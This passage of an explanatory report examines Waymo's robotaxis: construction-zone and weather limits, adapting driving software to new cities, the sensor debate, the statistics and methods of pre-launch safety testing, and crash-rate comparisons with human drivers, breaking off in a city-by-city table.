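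Waymo's trucks and cars had driven millions of freeway miles with specialists aboard, according to the company's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). Waymo then removed the specialists for employees' rides in Phoenix and opened freeway rides to the public 22 months later. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) named Austin and Atlanta as the next cities for freeway service. A year later, Aguilar Prieto listed Austin and Miami among the five areas with that service, but not Atlanta.

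Braking distance does not seem to be why the service ended. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in the two incidents behind California's ban, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

### When the road contradicts the map

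Waymo's software compares its stored map with live sensor readings, which sometimes differ. If the software relies too much on the map, the car drives into a closed lane. If it relies too much on the sensors, a cone that fell off a truck can make the car brake hard at 65 miles an hour with traffic behind it. Engineers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but to reduce both, the software has to interpret the scene more accurately.

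Updating the map faster helps only up to a point. Waymo describes an automated system that updates its maps continuously, and a car that finds a closure could warn the rest of the fleet. But the first car to reach a closure gets no warning, and road crews often set up at night and move as they work. Each car also builds a map from live sensor data as it drives, so it doesn't rely entirely on the stored one.

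A path into a closed lane can also pass the usual checks because the lane may be empty. Cones stand several meters apart, and crews leave gaps for their own trucks, so the path may hit nothing and stay within the car's physical limits. To reject it, the software must recognize that the cones together mark the lane as closed. The slower model that interprets whole scenes could help, but at 65 miles an hour the car travels 29 meters for every second the model takes to respond.

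Waymo (2023) described its cars steering around cones and responding to handheld signs in some of the country's largest cities, but in 2026 they still did not handle construction zones consistently, especially at freeway speed. Waymo made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars still entered active construction zones afterward. According to Sataua, California will keep its restrictions until the company demonstrates that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

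### Rain, fog, snow and ice

Bad weather makes it harder for the cars to see and to stop, and Waymo has made more progress on seeing. Heaters and cleaning systems keep the sensors clear, and Waymo redesigned its lidar to cope better with spray from vehicles on wet freeways. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions the cars already handled.

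Better sensors cannot restore grip, however. According to the table, a car traveling at 25 miles an hour can stop in 15 meters on a dry street but needs 48 meters on ice. To stop in 15 meters on ice, it would have to be going about 13 miles an hour. So the software has to identify the surface before the car needs to brake. Waymo says its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Each car can also share the road conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in the city.

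Snow also brings back the map problem. It covers lane markings and curbs, and plowed banks narrow the street. Drivers then follow each other's tire tracks, which may not match the painted lanes. A car that keeps strictly to its mapped lane could be out of line with other traffic.

Waymo has much less experience with snow. In October 2025, it reported having driven tens of thousands of miles in it, in places such as upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. By then it had driven over 100 million driverless miles, so the snow miles equaled at most 0.1% of that total. Waymo uses simulation to make up some of the difference. In one example, the software ran on a simulated Bourbon Street in New Orleans after a kind of snowfall the city sees about once a century.

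Waymo says its sixth-generation system will let it expand to places with extreme winter weather, but its operating domain in California still excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Denver is now entering its first winter with public riders. Waymo can pause rides during a storm, which limits the danger but may leave people in cold cities without the service when they most want it.

### Moving to a new city

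The work needed to expand to a new city depends on how well the driving software carries over. Cities differ in their road layouts, traffic rules and driving habits, such as how small a gap drivers will accept at a junction.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to adapt driving software to a new city without recordings of local drivers. The method, NOMAD, needs only the city's lane map and some general facts, such as speed limits and traffic density. A grant from Waymo funds Wang.

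The researchers first trained a model to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nine-second traffic scenes from Boston. They then built a simulator from a map of Singapore, placed cars on its roads and gave each a destination. The same model controlled every car, so it trained against copies of itself, a method called self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road.

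These rewards alone could produce cars that arrive on time but drive in ways no human would. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the original imitation model. In simplified form, training maximized

reward − 0.08 × *D*(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the Boston model, π is the adapted one, and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows when π gives little probability to moves that π₀ makes often. The training took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip.

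The team then tested the models on 800 other scenes from Singapore. A car succeeded if it reached its destination within nine seconds. The realism score measures how closely the simulated driving resembles that of local people.

| Driving model | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston model, unchanged | 42% | 0.680 |
| Model imitating 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55% | 0.701 |
| Boston model after self-play on Singapore's map | 87 to 94% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
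| Recorded human drivers, converted to the simulator's set of moves | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges cover versions of the model saved at different points in training. The best version succeeded more often than the recorded humans, but that doesn't mean it drives better, because converting the humans' smooth paths into the simulator's coarser steps presumably lowered their score.

Most of the improvement came from fewer cars leaving the road. These failures fell from 36 to 0.9 percent, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. Singapore drives on the left, which explains part of the problem. In the reverse experiment, a Singapore model that had not been adapted to Boston kept left there, and one of its cars hit another head-on.

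The model improved much less in Singapore when it did its self-play in Boston than when it used the Singapore map, so practice did not carry over well between cities. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the training gave only modestly better results than the map alone. A company entering a new country might therefore need fewer local recordings than engineers have assumed.

The result is far from a working taxi. A collision rate of 0.7 percent in nine-second scenes works out to about one collision every 21 minutes of driving, or every nine miles at 25 miles an hour. The simulator also supplied the position of every nearby car, so the model never had to work with sensor data. The researchers say that the maps missed some curbside parking and that local customs are hard to capture. They present the method as a cheap way to adapt software and do not claim it is ready for the road.

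Waymo now faces this question in practice, because it has announced service in Singapore and plans to start in London, where traffic also drives on the left.

### Cameras alone, or more

Waymo and its rivals disagree about how much equipment a robotaxi needs. Tesla relies on cameras and a single "end-to-end" network, which turns raw images into steering commands. Some rivals also say detailed maps are unnecessary, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

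The best argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so light must carry enough information for driving. The remaining problem is interpreting it, which better AI can do. A car with only cameras is also cheaper and can learn from the millions of ordinary cars that already have them. If it didn't need a stored map, it could in principle drive anywhere, as a licensed driver can.

Waymo's best counterargument is that cameras judge distance poorly at long range. A computer can estimate an object's distance from the difference between two cameras' views, but that difference shrinks as the object gets farther away, so the error grows with the square of the distance. PlusAI (2025), a self-driving truck company that uses lidar, gives the example of a camera system that is accurate to within 8 meters at 100 meters but off by more than 30 meters at 200. Lidar largely avoids this problem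 because it measures distance directly.

Triangulation error is mostly an argument for lidar on freeways, because the error shrinks quickly at shorter distances. If it is 8 meters at a distance of 100 meters, it is between four and five meters at 76 meters, the stopping distance from 65 miles an hour, and under 20 centimeters at 15 meters, the stopping distance from 25. A moving car can also refine its estimate as it gets closer. At city speeds, Waymo has a better case in darkness, glare and fog. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed, but Axios gives no figures for the difference.

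The price gap has also narrowed. Waymo says that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years.

The Singapore experiment gives some support to each side of the debate over maps. A simple lane map produced most of the gain, which favors Waymo, but Wang and colleagues describe such maps as widely available and inexpensive, so a rival could use them too. They also cite work by the British company Wayve in which large models drove in new cities without local training when those cities resembled the ones in the training data. Waymo's main arguments for its more detailed maps are that they let it check the system before launch, so that the first rider in a city can travel without a driver, and that they help in poor visibility.

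The dispute over end-to-end networks is fairly narrow, because Waymo also trains its main model from end to end. Training can therefore use an error in the final path to correct every earlier stage. The difference is that Waymo's model also outputs a list of objects and road features, which a separate layer uses to check the path. Thirumalai says the check is needed because even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and a car on the road can't retry after a mistake. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot program and co-founded Aurora with Urmson, has described Tesla's approach as "train and pray", because it fixes problems by adding data without proving that they are gone.

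Anderson was a competitor when he said so, and Waymo has an interest too. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favor the company with the longest record. One of them treats improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets as a rebuke to Tesla. Waymo reasons that a supervisor hides the software's mistakes by correcting them early. Its own freeway program is fairly good evidence for this, since supervised driving worked there a dozen years before the public could ride.

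The freeway closures of 2026 complicate Waymo's case for using more than cameras. The cars that entered the construction zones had lidar, radar, cameras and a detailed map. Their sensors probably detected the cones, in which case the cars failed to interpret what they detected. Camera advocates say interpretation is the main difficulty. But it would be just as hard for a car with fewer sensors, which would also have less information.

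## How safety is tested before a driverless launch

Before Waymo takes the specialist out of the driver's seat, it has to decide that the software is safe enough to drive alone. The company had driven millions of miles on public roads by 2020, but fatal crashes are so rare that no test fleet could drive far enough to measure their rate. Waymo has therefore judged its software largely by reconstructing past crashes, staging new emergencies and reviewing the results internally.

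### Three divided by the death rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they are safe. It began with the easiest case, a fleet that kills nobody.

Suppose a car's true rate is *r* deaths per mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. For 95 percent confidence that the car is no deadlier than a human driver, the test must be so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing it without a death:

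e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3 / *r*

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock published this estimate, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009.

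The required mileage has hardly changed since. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million, but one quarter may not represent a year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for the whole first half.

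All these figures assume that no one dies during the test. If one person does, even through another driver's fault, the same method requires about 430 million miles at the 2025 rate. The national rate may also be too lenient a standard because it includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as people on the road overall. Kalra and Paddock point out that excluding them would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

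Waymo had far less than this when it opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles in 2019, mostly with a safety driver, and had no severe collision. An average human driver would have had about a 94 percent chance of driving that far without a death, and a driver ten times as deadly would have had about an even chance.

### Proving a modest improvement

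Driving 275 million miles without a death would suggest only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are somewhat better takes far more miles, because the company must distinguish between two similar death rates.

Suppose the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the cars in about 43. A count that averages 43 typically differs from that average by about 6.6, the square root of 43, through chance alone. The gap of 11 deaths is only about 1.6 times that variation, barely enough for 95 percent confidence. About half the time, the cars would be involved in slightly more deaths than their average of 43, and the test would fail to show the real improvement.

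For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the distance is

*n* = *r*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁))²

where *r*₀ is the human rate and *r*₁ the cars' rate. The number 1.645 sets the 95 percent confidence, and 0.842 sets the 80 percent chance of success. This comes to more than 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

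Less serious crashes happen more often, so they take fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all for 95 percent confidence:

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
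| 20 percent better than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company could learn something about injuries from a few million test miles, but almost nothing about deaths. Even the injury figures are based on a constant rate for human drivers, though the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because carmakers built safer cars.

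Software also changes during a long test. If Waymo releases a new version after 100 million miles, those miles are evidence about slightly different software. Waymo uses data from earlier versions where it considers the behavior still relevant, but someone has to judge how much of that data applies to the new one.

The calculation poses a problem for regulators. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately "until many, many autonomous vehicles hit the roads". Waymo's driverless cars reached 270 million miles in June 2026, almost six years after the public launch in Phoenix. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, staged tests and pilot programs as other ways to assess safety, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

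### An event once in 10 million miles

Death rates average over every kind of danger, so testing also has to cover specific rare situations, which a large fleet encounters constantly.

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* equates a million miles with over 80 years of driving for an average American. At that rate, one person would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about once in 800 years. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would meet it about 20 times a year. If 100 different situations were equally rare, the fleet would meet one of them about 2,000 times a year, or more than five times a day.

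A test program could easily miss most of them. Testers driving 6.1 million miles would have about a 46 percent chance of meeting each situation at least once, so on average they would see fewer than half of the hundred. If they never see a certain situation in that distance, then by the rule of three they can be 95 percent confident only that it happens less than about once in two million miles, so the fleet could still meet it nearly 100 times a year.

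Human drivers collectively meet such situations far more often, because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. But they respond in different ways, and most of them probably cope. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car misreads a situation, the others are likely to misread it too. A single correction can also fix all of them, if Waymo notices the problem.

### Rebuilding fatal crashes

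Waymo's first published attempt to test its software on deadly situations was *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The paper, written entirely by Waymo employees, started from the fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which was part of the company's service area near Phoenix.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders. Its experts did not know that Waymo was the client. The researchers left out vehicles that Waymo's minivan could not reasonably replace, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks, and roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour. That left 72 crashes. In simulation, the researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. It replaced the driver who created the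 danger, for example by running a red light, in 52 simulations and the driver who had to respond in 39.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive because many of the original drivers had sped, run red lights or failed to yield, and software that obeys traffic law will not repeat those mistakes. The software might make mistakes that no human in Chandler made in those ten years, and the researchers acknowledge that this test could not reveal them.

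In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes in the bottom row, the software needed no hard braking or swerving because it had slowed early or kept its distance. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one such case, in which the simulated car has a green light but slows because it predicts that a speeding car will run the red. In the four crashes that the software only made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment. In the three it could not avoid or make less severe, another vehicle hit it from behind.

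In every crash in the sample, the human driver had failed. Another human in the same position would also have avoided some of these crashes, especially if the first driver had been drunk or looking at a phone. So an 82 percent success rate does not show that the software drives better than a competent person.

The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which police reports seldom record, and assumed average sensor performance. The researchers reconstructed each crash once, except where they varied the unknown timing of a traffic light. The simulated car avoided some intersection crashes only narrowly, so a slightly different speed or position might have changed the result. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested old software on minivans that Waymo has since retired.

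### The attentive driver

To get a stronger comparison, Waymo built a model of a better human driver. The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and has "eyes on the conflict". Waymo's researchers acknowledge that no real person is always this attentive.

The model's reaction time depends on how quickly a danger becomes obvious. When an oncoming car begins to drift into a left turn, for example, a driver at first expects it to wait, then sees growing evidence that it won't, and finally reacts. Waymo's researchers define the ramp-up time as the time from the first surprising sign to the moment when the danger is plain. They fitted a straight line relating reaction time to ramp-up time in recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, so the model reacts later when the ramp-up is longer.

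The simulated driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 meters per second squared in a little under three tenths of a second. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and while swerving right. They keep the best of the three outcomes, which is generous because a real driver has to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to the 16 Chandler simulations that had required an urgent maneuver by Waymo's software.

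| | Crashes avoided, of 16 | Serious-injury risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 (75%) | 93% |
| Attentive-driver model | 10 (62.5%) | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence that the software reacts better than an attentive person. The results are stronger evidence that attention matters, since the simulated attentive driver removed most of the injury risk in situations that had killed someone.

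Even in that comparison, the modeled attentive driver enters each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, and takes over only for the emergency maneuver. An attentive person who had been driving faster would have done worse than the model. But starting from the software's speed and position can also hide a fault in the software. Suppose the software fails to slow down beside a row of parked cars, and a woman steps out between two of them. The modeled driver approaches just as fast. If both hit her, the software scores as well as the model, although a careful person would have slowed down earlier.

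In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), another team estimated whether a skilled, attentive driver could have avoided a given crash, and found that the answer "strongly depends on the chosen human driver model". At 25 miles an hour, the average driver in the earlier stopping-distance table needs 24 meters to stop. The driver that road designers assume, who reacts more slowly and brakes more gently, needs 46. If a child runs out 30 meters ahead, a collision counts as preventable only when the average driver is the standard. Waymo can make its own standard stricter or looser by changing how quickly its model driver reacts. It assumes a faster reaction for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

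### Staging emergencies

The Chandler crashes were too few to test each new release, so Waymo uses a much larger library of emergency scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) described the library when the company was starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

Engineers list the ways another road user could surprise the car, using crash databases, recordings of ordinary driving and Waymo's own logs. Then they act out many of these on a closed track. To stage a pedestrian suddenly breaking away from a crowd, they can use real people as the crowd, or mannequins if the maneuver is too dangerous. The crew rehearses with only one participant moving at a time and marks a line that nobody may cross. A car with Waymo's sensors records the scene.

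Engineers then turn the recording into a simulation and can make it harder, for instance by having the pedestrian step out sooner. They build scenes entirely on a computer when staging them would be too dangerous or impractical, as with high-speed crashes or encounters with light rail trains. Every new release has to drive through the library in simulation.

For San Francisco and Phoenix, the library held over 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Engineers sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than the attentive-driver model in each group, and no more events with a high risk of serious injury. It also had to do at least as well as the model across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. This prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results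 with pedestrians, although within a group the software can still fail scenarios that the model passes. Waymo's software met the standard.

Waymo also checks the simulator before each new driverless launch by running about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. It uses soft mannequins and lets the car hit them if it fails to stop. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests. This is a sensible check, but it mainly covers low-speed encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, because letting a robotaxi hit a truck would be dangerous.

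A worse score does not always mean worse driving. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new release braked earlier and harder. Waymo's reviewers decided that the new behavior was more cautious and left it unchanged, since the group still passed. They may well have been right, but they relied on human judgment, because the score alone favored the older software.

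The library also does not weight emergencies by how often they happen, so a pass cannot be converted into a crash rate. The test does not cover broken sensors, or crashes in which the robotaxi stops suddenly and a car that was not involved in the original conflict hits it. Waymo examines some of these risks by other methods.

### Twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. It is evidently the paper on pre-deployment criteria that Waymo's September 2026 safety post directs readers to. Waymo applies the criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

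| Criterion | What Waymo's reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Emergencies that others start, compared with the attentive driver |
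| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
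| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Known risks that remain above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

The predicted collision rate comes closest to what Kalra and Paddock wanted to measure. To estimate it, Waymo combines the crashes its cars have had with simulated ones. If a specialist took the wheel during a test, for instance, engineers simulate what would have happened if the car had kept driving itself. They also run new software through old recordings, and by 2023 Waymo had simulated tens of billions of miles. Engineers cannot simply apply the rule of three to those miles, because a thousand simulated trips down one recorded street can vary the traffic but are not a thousand independent samples of real driving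 conditions.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after Waymo has fixed what it can. To assess it, Waymo's reviewers compare each of the twelve criteria with a target set in advance, then weigh the results together without a formula, a process Favarò and colleagues call "qualitative aggregation". No criterion takes priority over the rest. A single weak result seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already under way.

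Waymo has a sound reason for avoiding a single score, since a fleet with a low average crash rate could still routinely drive dangerously around cyclists, and one that passes every individual test could still crash too often overall. But weighing all the evidence together leaves a lot of room for discretion, especially when a launch is already late.

The expert in charge of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects it. The board can also attach conditions, such as a limit on the fleet's miles, a slower rollout, or fewer miles in a city where the company is less sure of the weather. If reviewers feared that a new release might cause a serious crash once in 10 million miles, a limit of 500,000 miles would hold the expected number of such crashes to 0.05 while they monitored its performance.

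Outsiders can see this procedure but not the numerical targets a release must meet. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and say that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. A separate team writes the safety case, the documented argument that the process works, but everyone who reviews it works for Waymo, including the people in charge of the test methods. So outsiders can't tell from the criteria how narrowly a release passed, or whether a stricter company would have rejected it.

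### Situations nobody thought to test

Before the San Francisco launch, Kusano and colleagues checked the completeness of their library against 419 conflicts from road tests. In each conflict, a specialist had taken over, and simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. The library had no equivalent for 106 of the conflicts, or 25 percent.

Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library already covered most of what the cars met, and that road tests are a useful way to fill the gaps. Both points are true, but a quarter is a large share to have missed after Waymo had spent about six years developing the method. Many of the missing conflicts were ordinary. In 46 of them, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated.

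A new city brings more situations to test. In Waymo's data, crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and fast scooter and skateboard riders passed close to the car 17 times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Engineers added test scenes to match, including one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. They based these scenes on counts of what was already on the streets, which don't help with situations that haven't happened yet.

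One way Waymo tests safety is to track how quickly reviewers find new kinds of dangerous situations. If they find ten new kinds of high-injury situation in one month and one in the next, after a similar amount of searching, they have some reason to think that few remain. This works only for conditions like those they have already searched, so a falling rate of discovery on city streets is little evidence that few dangers remain on freeways.

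Waymo also generates artificial scenes to look for failures, but these may share the driving software's blind spots. The collision tests don't penalize a car for driving into an empty, closed lane, because there is nothing there to hit. Other criteria, such as compliance with the rules of the road, have to catch that error. Waymo knew construction zones were a hazard before its cars drove into them on freeways in 2026, but its reviewers still approved software that could not handle them reliably.

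No testing method finds every problem before launch, so Waymo relies on gradual release to limit the harm from those that remain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described monitoring the cars after approval to see whether they performed as the reviewers had assumed. Under the 2025 criteria, the company can suspend part or all of the service in response to what it finds. This approach is close to the pilot program that Kalra and Paddock recommended, but they wanted government, insurers and the public to share in it, while Waymo largely runs its own.

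Gradual release takes time and still misses rare situations. Even if Waymo's cars had driven a million miles during the 22 months of employee-only freeway rides, they would have had only about a one in ten chance of encountering a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles.

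## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Once Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, the company can count their crashes instead of predicting them. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in the five areas Waymo includes in its safety statistics: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Researchers compare the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The robotaxi rate is fairly easy to calculate, and most of the disagreement is about the human rate.

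### How to build the comparison

Counts of robotaxi crashes start from the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, which need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 cars. Companies file updates, and two firms may have to report the same crash, so these records covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 in which a person was driving, the car was off the public road, or nothing happened that most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car. They also removed two whose reports were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

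The next step is to compare crashes of similar severity. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact. Human crash rates come from police records, and people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as those in which someone reports an injury or an airbag goes off. Teoh and his co-authors instead read every robotaxi report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash.

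The human drivers also have to be on comparable roads in the same years. In the cities the institute studied, 22 percent of human crashes happened on interstates and freeways, where Waymo was not yet carrying the public, so both comparisons leave those roads out. Waymo also weights the human crash rate by neighborhood, because people crash more often in dense districts. If half of Waymo's miles are downtown, the downtown human rate gets half the weight.

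Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, or about 60 percent of those that only damage property. Waymo corrects its human injury rate by dividing it by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that people report, which raises it from about 2.6 per million miles to 3.77. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag crashes, so those are probably too low.

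Comparisons can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo car collides with a pickup truck, Waymo's count includes only its own car, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

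### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its results on a web page it calls the safety hub. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages on that page, so they may be off by one or two.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers over the same miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
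| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

These include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside the Waymo or out. The figure for serious injuries is the most impressive, but it is based on three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Three crashes in one period are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per period. Compared with the human benchmark of 58, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks a crash "unknown" until it gets one. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

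The hub pools every mile since 2020, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see. An earlier version gave figures to March 2026, which makes it possible to work out a separate rate for the next three months. In that time the cars drove 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. Waymo may have revised some older cases between the two versions, but there is no sign that rapid growth made the cars crash more often. The hub leaves out the newest cities, including Dallas, Houston and Miami, so it can't show how the cars perform in their first months in a new place.

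When Waymo announced these results, it wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is 1,024 minus 183, and the 1,024 is an estimate. It includes roughly 330 crashes that the police never recorded, which Waymo adds through its correction. Most of those crashes probably do happen, but without them the difference would be about 510.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a scientific journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier paper by much of the same team found an 80 percent lower injury rate over 7.1 million miles. The headline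 figure has hardly changed since then, although the mileage has grown 38-fold. The earlier paper found a smaller reduction, 55 percent, in police-reported crashes, most of which injure nobody.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison that used third-party liability claims instead of crash reports. In such a claim, someone demands payment from the insured driver for an injury or damage. People outside Waymo make these claims, mostly against the driver they blame, so a Waymo hit from behind at a red light should seldom lead to a claim against Waymo.

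Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers insured in the same zip codes. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

The larger study also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, many of which had automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, to test whether its advantage came from having modern cars. Waymo (2024) reported 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these drivers had. The two sets of figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims than the average car and perhaps 20 percent fewer injury claims. New equipment therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

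Insurance claims also have weaknesses as evidence. People may be quicker to claim against a company owned by Alphabet than against a neighbor, which would make Waymo look worse, but Waymo's camera footage may discourage weak claims. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis without insurers' records, whereas Waymo's crash reports are public.

### The institute's study

Teoh and his co-authors judged that 159 of the 736 crashes they studied, or 22 percent, were serious enough that a reasonable person would or might have called the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those 89 crashes happened with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same urban areas.

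| City | Waymo's crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million | Humans, per million | Difference | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66 to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4 to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37 to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |
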